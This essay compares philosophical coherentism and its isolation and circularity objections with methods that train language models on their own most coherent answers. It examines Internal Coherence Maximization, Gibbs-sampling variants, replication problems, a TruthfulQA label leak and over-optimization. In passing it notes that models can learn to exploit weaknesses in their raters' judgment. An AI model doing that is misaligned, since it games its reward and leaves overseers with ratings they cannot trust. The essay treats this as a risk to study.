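# Coherentism and Its Classic Objections, Applied to AI Self-Training

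## Coherentism and models that learn from their own answers

Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by its fit with the believer's other beliefs, and that it need not rest on basic beliefs. W. V. Quine, Keith Lehrer and Laurence BonJour all defended versions of this view, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, it remains a minority position among philosophers of knowledge and is probably widely accepted only in moral philosophy. Some methods for training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now use much the same idea. The model answers a large set of questions, an algorithm searches for the answers that fit together best, and the model trains on those answers as though someone had checked them, although nobody has. The old objections to coherentism are mostly doubts about whether fit among beliefs has anything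 to do with truth, and anyone who trains a model this way has reason to ask the same about its answers.

### Reasons for reasons

The regress problem motivates coherentism. A person who believes that tomorrow is Wednesday probably does so because they believe that today is Tuesday and that Wednesday comes after Tuesday. Those two beliefs support the first only if they are justified themselves, so they need reasons, and those reasons need reasons in turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Justification* (2003) gives the example of a belief based on mere prejudice, which is unjustified and so cannot justify another belief. The chain of reasons can stop somewhere, continue without end, or return to a belief already in it. Skeptics think none of these options works and conclude that no belief is justified. Infinitists accept the endless chain.

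Foundationalists end the chain of justification at basic beliefs, which do not get their support from other beliefs. Descartes required basic beliefs to be self-evident and all other beliefs to follow from them by deduction, a standard few ordinary beliefs would meet. Later foundationalists required less. For them, an experience of seeing rain might give some support, open to correction, to the belief that it is raining. Weak foundationalists require even less, holding that coherence can strengthen beliefs that already have a little credibility of their own. Unlike full coherentists, they do not think coherence can create credibility from nothing.

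The remaining option is a circle, which seems the worst of all. Someone who defends C by citing B, and B by citing A, gets nowhere by then defending A with C, and a larger circle is no better. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), BonJour responds by rejecting the picture of justification as a chain. He argues that a whole system of beliefs is justified first, and single beliefs are then justified as members of it. Coherentists like to compare the system to an arch, whose stones hold one another up. Hauptli's *Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5* (2013) sets out the account in four stages: the believer can infer the belief from others she holds; her beliefs as a whole cohere; the system is therefore justified; and the belief is justified as a member of that system. BonJour thought everyday arguments still look like chains because people soon reach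 a premise that nobody present disputes.

This reply may not fully answer the circularity objection. The system is still justified by beliefs that support one another in a loop, so the coherentist has to maintain that mutual support is legitimate, while a critic who simply denies this begs the question. Belonging to a coherent system also seems too little to justify a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a belief that is the only one that doesn't fit in an otherwise strikingly coherent system. It seems wrong to count that belief as justified because the others cohere. The same problem arises in training, where a thousand answers can score well as a set even though some of them are bad.

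### Truth, support and the rules of probability

A coherence theory of justification is easy to confuse with a coherence theory of truth, on which a proposition is true just in case it coheres with a certain set of propositions. Few philosophers now accept the coherence theory of truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that "I am a coffee cup" coheres with "I am in the kitchen cupboard" and "I weigh 7 ounces", but is false. BonJour took truth to be correspondence with the facts. He therefore needed to connect coherence to truth, because he held, according to Hauptli (2013) in *Lectures on Bonjour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*, that a theory of justification must include some argument that people who follow its standards are likely to arrive at truth. If truth were coherence, a language model's best-fitting answers would be true by definition, leaving little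 to investigate.

Coherence here mainly means mutual support among the members of a set of beliefs or answers. In 1934, A. C. Ewing required each member to follow logically from the rest, a standard that almost no real set of beliefs meets. C. I. Lewis required only that the rest, taken together, make each member more probable. Suppose that John was at the scene of a robbery, that he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and that he deposited a large sum in the bank the next day. None of these follows logically from the other two, but any two make the third more likely, so the set is coherent by Lewis's definition. Consistency is a much weaker condition, requiring only that the members not contradict one another. "Joan is sitting", "2 + 2 = 4" and "tomorrow is Wednesday" are consistent, but none of them makes the others more likely.

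Probabilistic coherence, by contrast, means that a person's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability, whatever they are about. Someone 70 percent confident of rain should be 30 percent confident of no rain. If she is instead 50 percent confident of no rain, she will consider 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 50 cents a fair price for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and is certain to get back only $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Neither kind of coherence guarantees the other. Her degrees of belief about Joan, arithmetic and Wednesday could obey the rules even if none of these beliefs supported another, and a detective could hold the three beliefs about John while being 80 percent sure that John was at the scene and 40 percent sure that he was not.

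BonJour's own account of a coherent system draws on several considerations at once. In plain words, they are these:

1. The beliefs do not contradict one another.
2. The system contains few beliefs that it also rates as very improbable.
3. Many strong inferences connect the beliefs.
4. The beliefs do not fall apart into islands with no inferences between them.
5. Few facts within the system stand out as anomalies that it cannot explain.

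The first condition, consistency, is strict, and the others are matters of degree. BonJour did not say how to weigh them against one another, so his account doesn't settle which system is more coherent when one has more connections and another has fewer anomalies. The third condition also favors big systems merely because they have room for more connections, though dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs could correct this. Even consistency is hard to check. Hauptli quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who cites Christopher Cherniak's point that an ideal computer would take about twenty billion years to check 138 independent propositions for consistency with a truth table.

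One of two long-standing objections to coherentism, the isolation objection, is that a belief system can be coherent without any connection to the facts. Coherence depends only on how the beliefs relate to one another.

The alternative systems objection is that incompatible belief systems can be equally coherent. Coherence then cannot pick out the true one.

### How a language model learns

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Given "New Orleans is in", a good model assigns high probability to "Louisiana" and hardly any to "aardvark", an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024). In pretraining, the model predicts how a passage continues from its beginning, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual continuation more probable.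 Repeating this a great many times produces a pretrained model. Its pretrained prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before any further training.

A label is the answer attached to a question. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) worked with items such as the claim that San Francisco and Los Angeles get less rainfall than Boston, which is labeled "True" or "False". A ground-truth label is an answer that comes from outside the model and is treated as correct, though its source can be less reliable than the name suggests. When the task was to say which of two chatbot responses was more helpful and harmless, Wen and colleagues took the majority vote of four people as correct. For school mathematics, they had another language model check each solution's steps against reference solutions.

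Labels can influence a model in two ways. The developer can put several labeled questions in the prompt before a new question, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Or the developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the labeled examples and so changing its parameters. Some fine-tuning instead uses a reward, a number that scores each output, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of turning a pretrained model into a chatbot, people rate the model's responses and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings.

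All of this is limited by the people doing the labeling. A model can pick up mistakes in the demonstrations it learns from, or learn to exploit weaknesses in its raters' judgment, and some tasks are too hard for people to judge. Wen and colleagues asked five annotators to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators were right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model given correct labels reached 80 percent, so it had evidently learned something that the annotators could not have taught it.

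Self-training means training a model on labels, answers or rewards that it produced itself. Its appeal is that it could draw out what a model has already learned without waiting for a person who can check it. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method Wen and colleagues propose, does this by searching for labels that are mutually predictable and logically consistent. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that any improvement made without outside correction comes from the pretrained prior. The self-training step uses no outside labels, but the model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they describe the whole process, including pretraining, as semi-supervised.

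### Matching beliefs to answers

The comparison between the philosophy and the training methods rests on four correspondences.

| Theory of justification | Self-training |
|---|---|
| Belief | Answer |
| Belief system | Labeling: one complete assignment of answers to a set of questions |
| Experience | Outside data |
| Justification | Expected accuracy |

The analogy between a person's beliefs and a model's answers is loose. A belief lasts, while a model produces an answer on request and may produce a different one when the wording changes. A person who notices that two of her beliefs clash can ask which has better support, but a reward for agreement does not depend on which answer has better support. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) considers an AI agent whose conclusions conflict with its own assessments of whether they are justified, and argues that training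 the two to agree can succeed by making either one worse. Agreement after training could mean that the agent reasons better, or that it has learned to approve of whatever it concludes.

A labeling also contains much less than a belief system. Qiu and colleagues, who call a complete labeling a deterministic policy, compare the search for a coherent one to reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's name for the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and particular judgments until they agree. But a list of true and false labels contains no principles or explanations, and the connections BonJour wanted between beliefs exist only in the probabilities the model assigns to one answer given the others.

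A person keeps having new experiences, and some of them contradict what she thinks. A model's pretraining text was collected earlier, and self-training by itself adds nothing to it. Most of that text is also closer to testimony than to perception, because it is what other people wrote about the world. How far coherent answers can drift from the facts is partly an empirical question. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models choose settings for a compiler, which translates program code for a machine, and for a machine-learning system, explaining their choices as they went. With the compiler, the models' actions succeeded more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points, while with the machine-learning system their explanations were right more often than their actions succeeded, by 30 points. The explanations were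 coherent in both cases. The study covers only two domains, and the confidence interval on the combined 61-point difference runs from 33 to 91, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the gap between successful action and correct explanation seems real.

The weakest parallel between coherentism and self-training is the one between justification and expected accuracy. A careful person with misleading evidence can be justified and wrong, whereas expected accuracy is the share of correct answers one should expect from a method, which depends on how the world is. BonJour would also have objected that coherence justifies a belief only if the believer has some grasp of that coherence, while in self-training an algorithm can compute the coherence score without the model having any access to it. Still, BonJour's own requirement that standards of justification make truth likely connects justification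 to accuracy. A developer who wants correct answers can adopt that requirement without accepting the rest of BonJour's account.

### Whether models have beliefs at all

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that whether a language model ought to be coherent depends on its training. On their view, beliefs differ from imaginings in that a belief is defective if it is false. The internal states of a model that has only been pretrained serve to predict text. That text contains contradictions, so a model that reproduces them is predicting well, and norms of coherence do not apply to it. Fine-tuning that rewards truthfulness makes truth a standard for these states, which can then be beliefs, subject to the rules of both logic and probability. To apply the rules of probability, Hofweber and colleagues define a model's degree of belief in a proposition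 as the probability that it assents when asked whether the proposition is true, divided by the total probability that it assents or dissents. If a model puts 0.6 on "yes", 0.2 on "no" and the rest on evasions, its degree of belief is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. They concede that human feedback may reward what raters believe to be true rather than what is true.

Separately, attributing beliefs to the strongest models now seems to help predict what they do. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases drawn from kidney disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from its responses to some of the prompts and used it to predict its responses to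 the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact probabilistic coherence in the models it covers, though their degrees of belief generally needed only modest adjustment to obey the rules of probability. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether probabilities add up properly across the possible cases. Seven leading models varied about 4.5-fold on this measure, and persistent violations were a sign of error. Herrmann and Levinstein think coherence is too weak to be a test of belief, since many properties other than truth, such as "most Westerners believe this", divide sentences just as consistently.

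Hofweber and colleagues exempt pretrained models from norms of coherence, and ICM starts from such models. But the comparison with coherentism does not require those norms to apply, only that the models' outputs can be true or false. The label on the rainfall claim is right or wrong whatever state of the model produced it. Even if a model believes nothing, one can ask whether the best-fitting labeling is likely to be correct and whether a rival labeling fits equally well.

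## Training a model on its own most coherent answers

To find the best-fitting labeling, an algorithm needs a way to score fit and a way to search possible labelings. ICM, which Wen and colleagues published in June 2025 and revised in January 2026, uses a fairly simple score and a search that builds the labeling one question at a time.

### Scoring a labeling

To score a single label, ICM puts all the other questions and their labels in the model's prompt, adds the question at issue, and reads off the probability that the model assigns to its label. It does this for every question in turn and adds up the logarithms. The total is the mutual predictability of the labeling:

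P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled questions in D)

Here D is the set of labeled questions, xᵢ is a question and yᵢ is its label. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so neither is P. P is close to zero when the model can confidently predict every label from the others. This measure resembles C. I. Lewis's definition of coherence, except that P depends on how probable a label is given the others, not on how much the others raised its probability. A set of obvious answers would score well even if none of them supported another.

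A labeling can also score well for a bad reason. Language models tend to continue patterns, so if every label in the prompt is "True", the model will confidently predict another "True". To prevent this, Wen and colleagues subtract a penalty for contradictions. The developer writes a rule about which labels conflict. Two solutions to a math problem cannot both be correct if their final answers differ, and "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. I(D) counts the conflicts in the labeling, and the full score is:

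U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

α sets how much mutual predictability counts relative to consistency. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 when the search is too slow.

A small case shows how the two parts interact. Take four claims:

1. 7 + 5 is 12.
2. 7 + 5 is not 12.
3. 9 + 6 is 14.
4. 9 + 6 is not 14.

Exactly one of the first two claims is true, and exactly one of the last two, so only 4 of the 16 possible labelings are free of contradictions. The table shows scores for three of those and one contradictory labeling. The probabilities are invented, and each row uses the same probability for all four labels to keep the sums short.

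| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | P | I | U with α = 50 | U with α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, False, True (correct) | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 | −8.4 |
| False, True, True, False (reversed) | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 | −96.3 |
| True, False, True, False ("not" means false) | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −138.6 | −55.5 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.92 | −0.33 | 4 | −20.7 | −10.7 |

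The reversed labeling is as consistent as the correct one. Only mutual predictability separates them, because the reversed labels are hard to predict for a model trained on a lot of correct arithmetic. Labeling everything "True" produces two contradictions, and I is 4 because the formula counts each clashing pair in both orders. That penalty is enough for the correct labeling to score higher when α is 20, but when α is 50 the contradictory labeling scores slightly higher. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U on real data also left many contradictions, so they added a step to the search that repairs them directly.

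### Searching for a better one

A thousand true-or-false questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labelings, far too many to score. ICM instead uses a version of simulated annealing, a search technique that accepts some changes for the worse early on, to avoid getting stuck, and becomes choosier as it proceeds. It works as follows:

1. Pick about eight questions, label them at random, and repair any contradictions.
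2. Pick another question, which may or may not have a label already. Unlabeled questions that could conflict with a labeled one get extra weight, for example 100 times the usual.
3. Give it whichever label the model finds most probable, given all the current labels.
4. Repair contradictions. For a clashing pair, try every consistent combination of labels and choose the one with the highest U.
5. If U has gone up, keep the changes. If U has gone down by d, keep them with probability e^(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and gradually falls.
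6. Return to step 2.

The number of starting labels is a compromise. Without any, the model has too little context to understand the task and does little better than guessing, but if every question starts with a random label, the search often gets stuck in a bad labeling.

Suppose the search on the four arithmetic claims starts with claim 1 wrongly labeled "False" and claim 3 correctly labeled "False". It then picks claim 2, "7 + 5 is not 12", and the model answers "False". Claims 1 and 2 cannot both be false, so the algorithm compares the two consistent options. It should choose True for claim 1 and False for claim 2, since the model can add 7 and 5 correctly, and this corrects the wrong starting label. If the algorithm accepted or rejected the new label before resolving contradictions, it might reject a right answer because it contradicted an earlier wrong one. When Wen and colleagues started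 with eight wrong labels on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy dropped only moderately.

Step 5 can reject a new label even when the model finds it likely. Every new label adds a negative term to P, so it lowers U unless it makes the other labels more predictable. With α at 50, a new label that has a probability of 0.9 and leaves the others unchanged lowers U by 5.3. The search would accept it 59 percent of the time at the start, but less than 2 percent after a thousand steps, when T is about 1.3. A large α can therefore slow the search. In runs of 128 questions, ICM needed between two and four steps per label on average.

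Once the search ends, the developer fine-tunes the model on the labels or puts them in its prompt as examples. The basic method requires all the labeled questions to fit in the prompt at once, which rules out long texts. For those, Wen and colleagues split the data into parts, fine-tune a model on all the parts but one, and use it to relabel the part left out. The outcome of a search can also depend on its random start. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which uses ICM to infer the values of different kinds of people, therefore repeats the search several times and keeps the highest-scoring labeling.

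### How well it worked

Wen and colleagues tested ICM mainly on three tasks, with training sets of 2,000 to 2,600 items. In the first, the model judged whether solutions to GSM8K school mathematics problems were correct. In the second, it judged answers to TruthfulQA questions. In the third, it chose the more helpful and harmless of two responses from the Alpaca dataset. They used pretrained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, the 8B model for mathematics and the 70B model for the rest. The table shows percentage accuracy on test questions after training on labels from each source. It also includes a fourth task, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote.

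| Task | ICM | Ground-truth labels | Human annotators' labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 81.9 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Author gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | – | 77.0 |

ICM came within about a point of ground-truth labels wherever Wen and colleagues had them. It also beat labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a bigger model that had already learned from a great deal of human feedback. On Alpaca, it beat human labels by 2.5 points, but those labels were fairly noisy because each came from a single annotator, while the test used the majority vote of four. On author gender, it did far better than the annotators, who were 60 percent accurate. Their labels on the 48 training examples were only 53.8 percent accurate, and a model that learned from them did much worse than ICM.

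Wen and colleagues at first thought these results were too good to be true. They repeated the experiment with a copy of the data that contained no labels, and one of them replicated it separately with different code and a different model. They also tested whether other labels of similar accuracy would work as well, by adding random errors to correct labels until their accuracy matched ICM's. Models learned substantially less from these labels. The researchers think this is probably because ICM's labels agree better with the model's understanding of the task. If so, the errors in ICM's labels are probably misconceptions the model already had, and training on these errors could make the misconceptions harder to correct.

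Wen and colleagues also demonstrated a limit of ICM. They generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and they always counted that poem as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. Nothing the model had learned about good poetry favored the sun, so labels that fit its idea of good poetry would not be expected to match this rule. They conclude that ICM can elicit a concept only if it is salient, meaning that the model already represents it strongly.

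They also used ICM to train chatbots. In the 2025 version, a reward model based on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku learned from labels that no person had supplied, and the resulting assistant won 60 percent of its comparisons with one trained on human judgments. The 2026 revision used a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and about 5,000 response pairs labeled by ICM. This time the assistant only matched the human-supervised one on average, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Another of Anthropic's reward models was the judge in both experiments, so the comparisons measure how highly that model rates the responses.

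The reward models show a similar change. On RewardBench, a standard test of such models, training on 5,000 ICM-labeled pairs gave an average accuracy of 69 percent with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 79 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. This was slightly better than training on the same number of human labels for Haiku, but worse for Sonnet. On two hard parts of the test, where most of the reward models were close to guessing, Sonnet reached 66 percent with human labels. Good human labels evidently contained something that Sonnet's own answers did not. People also had to tell the model what to look for, in this case the response that was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". Wen, Ankner and colleagues accept in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that ICM still needs a task description or a written set of principles.

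### Which parts of ICM do the work

ICM differs in several ways from simply asking a model questions. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues built simpler methods that used some parts of ICM but never calculated mutual predictability, and tested them on the same datasets. For each method, they measured how much it closed the gap between a model with no examples in its prompt and one with many correctly labeled examples. If the first scored 50 percent and the second 70, a method that scored 65 would close three-quarters of the gap.

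Putting a few questions with random labels in the prompt recovered 53 to 93 percent of the improvement. Those labels contained no information about the right answers, so most of this gain must have come from showing the model the kind of question it would get and how to answer it. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the model within a point of its score with correct examples. The gap was larger on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, where random labels took the model to about 61 percent and 16 correct examples took it to about 68.

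Two additions closed most of the remaining gap. The first was bootstrapping, in which the model labeled some questions without help and its answers then served as examples for the next batch. The second was enforcing consistency by accepting the model's most confident answer to a problem and changing any label that conflicted with it. Together they closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap. When Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned models this way instead of adding examples to the prompt, the figure was 91 to 99 percent.

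These results suggest that ICM's elaborate search is mostly unnecessary on these tasks. Mutual predictability may still be useful, because bootstrapping chooses each label based on earlier ones and so tends to make the labels predictable from one another without calculating the score. ICM's search also takes a lot of compute. Scoring a labeling requires a separate prediction for every labeled question, so the total work grows with the square of the number of questions. With the 70B model, ICM took hours to label 256 questions on four high-end chips, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

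Part of ICM's apparent gain also came from a weak baseline. The prompts in the original experiments ended with a stray space, which in Llama's training text usually comes before a number. Given "The capital of France is" with a space after it, the model continued with a distance in kilometers. Removing the space improved the model's answers a little without examples, and more after random examples. On author gender, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75 percent without examples and about 78 percent with correct examples. The original paper reported about 65 percent without examples. If Shrivastava and colleagues' numbers are right, there was little left to elicit, though they were not sure why their result differed from the original.

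#### The leak in TruthfulQA

For TruthfulQA, the consistency rule revealed some of the answers. Each question has several candidate answers, and the rule required two candidates to have the same label if both were in fact true or both false, and opposite labels otherwise. Applying it therefore required knowing the ground-truth labels. It also differs from the rule Wen and colleagues describe in their summary, under which two different answers to a question cannot both be correct.

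One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host its country's government, and the candidates include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, so the rule gives them the same label. A model that is sure Rome is wrong then correctly labels Saint Petersburg false, even if it knows nothing about that city. The four answers also contradict one another, so the model will probably doubt that they are all true, which favors labeling them all false.

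The leak probably does not explain the whole result, since Wen and colleagues found that performance on TruthfulQA fell only moderately when they removed the consistency rule. But the leak makes 90.9 percent an unreliable measure of what a model can achieve without outside labels. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the same rule to make their comparison fair, so their TruthfulQA figures have the same problem. GSM8K and Alpaca provide better evidence because a developer can tell which of their labels conflict without knowing which are right.

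#### Larger datasets and a failed rerun

GSM8K and Alpaca contain over ten times as many labeled examples as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained on about 30,000 of these examples, ground-truth labels improved accuracy by roughly 10 points. In most cases the self-training methods gained nothing from the extra data, and some collapsed to between 50 and 55 percent accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Generating the labels once at the start, rather than updating them as the model changed, prevented the collapse but still produced no gain from the larger datasets. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM itself at this size. They argue that a large set of correct labels teaches the model something new, whereas self-training can only bring out what it already knows. On that view, ICM and ground-truth labels performed about equally well partly because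 Wen and colleagues used so few labels.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM on small datasets. They ran it on 256 Alpaca items, using the published code and settings that its creators confirmed. Label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent, below chance, before the run ended. On author gender, accuracy reached about 65 percent, then fell to about 60. Other researchers told them of similar problems. The accuracy figures in the original paper may therefore be hard to reproduce, even on tasks that suit the method.

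These tasks suited the method because the datasets had roughly equal numbers of true and false items, every item had an objective answer, and no other feature stood out more than correctness. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) later found that no existing technique did reliably well on datasets without these advantages.

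### Coherence as joint probability

Qiu and colleagues put ICM in a more general setting. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to all of them together. To calculate it, take the probability of the first answer, then the probability of the second given the first, then the third given the first two, and so on:

coherence = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ p(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

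If the model's predictions obeyed the rules of probability exactly, the order of the questions would make no difference. A real language model's predictions obey those rules only roughly, so the order can make some difference.

In the paper's example, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70 percent split equally among the four combinations of mustard or another sauce on burgers with ketchup or another sauce on fries. The best guess about burgers alone is mustard or "other", at 35 percent each, compared with 30 percent for mayonnaise. But the most probable pair of answers is mayonnaise on both, so choosing the best answer to each question separately misses it. Mayonnaise on both has a coherence of log₂ 0.3, or −1.74, while mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries has a coherence of log₂ 0.175, or −2.51.

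Coherence in this sense can also be understood in terms of compression. With the sign reversed, it is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the whole set of answers using a code based on the model's predictions. Answers that follow a common pattern take fewer bits than unrelated ones. Which patterns take few bits depends on the pretrained prior, and Qiu and colleagues have theorems about why a good prior matters.

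ICM's mutual predictability is a similar score, but it is based on predicting each answer from all the others, not just from those earlier in the list. In the sauce example, mayonnaise on burgers makes mayonnaise on fries certain, and the reverse, so the pair has a mutual predictability of 0, the highest possible score. Now suppose that only 1 percent of people use mayonnaise on both, and the rest divide equally among the other four combinations. The mayonnaise pair still scores 0, but its coherence drops to −6.6, against about −2 for each of the others. ICM's score would therefore favor an answer that is almost certainly wrong about a given person, because it measures how well the answers support one another, however implausible the whole set may be. Joint probability takes that plausibility into account. Qiu and colleagues expect the two scores to agree more closely when there are many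 questions, because a few more answers in the prompt then hardly change the model's predictions.

#### Resampling one answer at a time

Qiu and colleagues propose searching with Gibbs sampling, a standard method in statistics. It starts with some answer to every question, then repeatedly picks a question at random, discards its answer, and has the model generate a new one given all the other current answers. A setting called β controls how strongly the procedure favors probable answers. When β is 1, the procedure in the long run visits each complete set of answers in proportion to its joint probability. As β increases, it spends more of its time on the most coherent sets.

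That guarantee holds only in the long run. Suppose the procedure starts with mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Nobody in the example combines mayonnaise with either mustard or ketchup, so changing one sauce at a time can never lead to mayonnaise on both. If a few people did combine them, the procedure would eventually reach mayonnaise on both, but it might take a very long time. A high β would lengthen the wait by making the improbable intermediate steps even rarer.

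Debate between two copies of a model fits the same scheme. One copy answers "Why is this claim correct?" and the other answers "Why is it incorrect?" Each rewrites its argument in response to the other's latest one, which is Gibbs sampling with two questions. Over time, the process should favor pairs of arguments that anticipate each other. This equivalence covers only the exchange of arguments, not the decision about which side is right.

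Gibbs sampling can handle open-ended questions, whereas ICM needs a short list of possible answers. Qiu and colleagues tried it on GSM8K with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a very small model that already had some training as an assistant. Each run used 100 questions and lasted 40 rounds. To save time, they resampled answers in batches. In the most successful version, they kept a random quarter of the current answers in each round as examples in the prompt and had the model answer the rest again. Averaged over 100 runs, accuracy rose from 24.9 percent to 35.6 percent. Keeping 85 percent of the answers in each round raised it only to 27.7 percent.

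The model's parameters never changed, so the whole improvement came from its own earlier answers in the prompt. Meta reports that the same model scored 44.4 percent on GSM8K. The testing conditions differed, but the comparison suggests that resampling brought out ability the model already had.

### When a higher score means worse answers

Over-optimization means raising a training score past the point where the thing it stands for stops improving or gets worse. This can happen with the four arithmetic claims when α is 50, because the highest-scoring labeling in the table calls every claim true. A weaker search that stopped at the correct labeling would do better than one that found the highest score. A coherence score may be a good guide among ordinary labelings and still be highest for a bad one.

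In the GSM8K experiment, most of the gain in accuracy was real and lasted to the end, and over-optimization lowered accuracy by about a point at most. The best accuracy averaged 45.9 percent, about ten points above the final figure, and runs reached their best at around round 20 of 40. But Qiu and colleagues picked the best round of each run separately. Accuracy in a single run fluctuates by chance, so its best round will usually beat its last one even if there is no real decline. In a rerun with a larger evaluation, they also averaged the 100 runs before looking for the best round. Accuracy on the questions used in the sampling then peaked at 45.7 percent and ended at 44.9. Individual best rounds in the same rerun averaged 56.2 percent, so much of the apparent peak was noise. On 200 questions that never appeared in the sampling, accuracy started at 30.5 percent, peaked at 39.3 and ended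 at 38.1.

One reason may be that Qiu and colleagues took a precaution. In preliminary runs, where the model saw only the latest answers as examples, it sometimes collapsed into a narrow range of coherent but poor answers. They therefore had the model generate each new answer from the current prompt half the time and from the starting prompt the other half. Answers from the starting prompt do not depend on the model's later answers, so an early mistake has less chance to spread. The change made collapse less common and the results more consistent across runs. It works somewhat like the penalty that developers often use in reinforcement learning to keep a model close to its original behavior.

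Collapse can happen without the answers looking wrong. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job, and resampled the answers for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. When asked how photosynthesis works, the model eventually wrote "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The answers had become more alike and therefore easier to predict from one another, but they were hardly more useful to someone who wanted to know about photosynthesis. Qiu and colleagues say they chose this example partly because the effect was so clear. Two other setups showed the same trend less consistently.

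The failed rerun of ICM on Alpaca may be a more serious case, since accuracy fell by almost 30 points. Over-optimization would explain the drop if the score kept rising while the labels got worse. But Shrivastava and colleagues tracked the accuracy of the labels, not the score, so the search may have gone wrong and the score may have fallen too. Training a model on its own majority votes can also collapse, and *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) tries to predict when it will.

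Qiu and colleagues identify two general causes of over-optimization. First, the answers the model rates as probable differ slightly from what people want, and a thorough search exploits the difference. Second, the model trains on too many unlabeled questions in an area where it has seen little reliable data, so its own answers outweigh what it learned from outside. They recommend stopping earlier, using fewer questions, or lowering β to make the search less strict.

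To choose the right amount of any of these, a developer must know when the answers start getting worse, and the coherence score does not reliably show this. Stopping the Alpaca run at its peak would have given labels about 75 percent accurate, but only someone with the correct labels could have found the peak. For this reason, Shrivastava and colleagues declined to report the 75 percent as ICM's result. A few hundred checked answers might be enough to decide when to stop, but the method would then depend on outside labels.

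## The isolation objection and where facts enter a coherent system

A coherence score depends only on how the answers relate to one another, so it can rise while the answers get worse. Moritz Schlick made much the same complaint about a theory of knowledge in 1934, in a dispute with Otto Neurath, another member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists. Schlick's complaint is the classic source of the isolation objection.

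### Schlick's fairy tale

The dispute concerned protocol sentences, which record observations, such as "at 3:15 Otto perceived a table in the room". Neurath (1932), in *Protocol Sentences*, denied that they have any special standing. He compared scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea and can never put into dry dock. When a new sentence conflicts with the accepted ones, scientists can change the accepted ones or discard the new one, even if it is a protocol sentence. Neurath imagined a scholar, Kalon, who writes with both hands at once, recording with one that he saw nothing in the room but a table and with the other that he saw nothing but a bird. Both sentences report observations, but they cannot both be accepted. Neurath also imagined a machine that sorts protocol sentences and rings a bell at a contradiction. Someone must then replace the sentence or rebuild the machine.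 ICM's penalty for contradictions works much like this bell, since it registers a contradiction without indicating which answer is wrong.

Schlick (1934), in *The Foundation of Knowledge*, objected that if truth is coherence, a fairy tale without contradictions is as true as a chemistry textbook. By coherence he meant only the absence of contradiction. The storyteller could avoid conflict with astronomy by setting the tale on a distant star that nobody can observe, or could simply insist that everyone else change their statements to fit the tale. They could not reply that their observations contradict it, since only agreement among statements counts. The objection also works against mutual support as a theory of justification, because a novelist can make the events of a story explain one another without giving anyone a reason to believe them.

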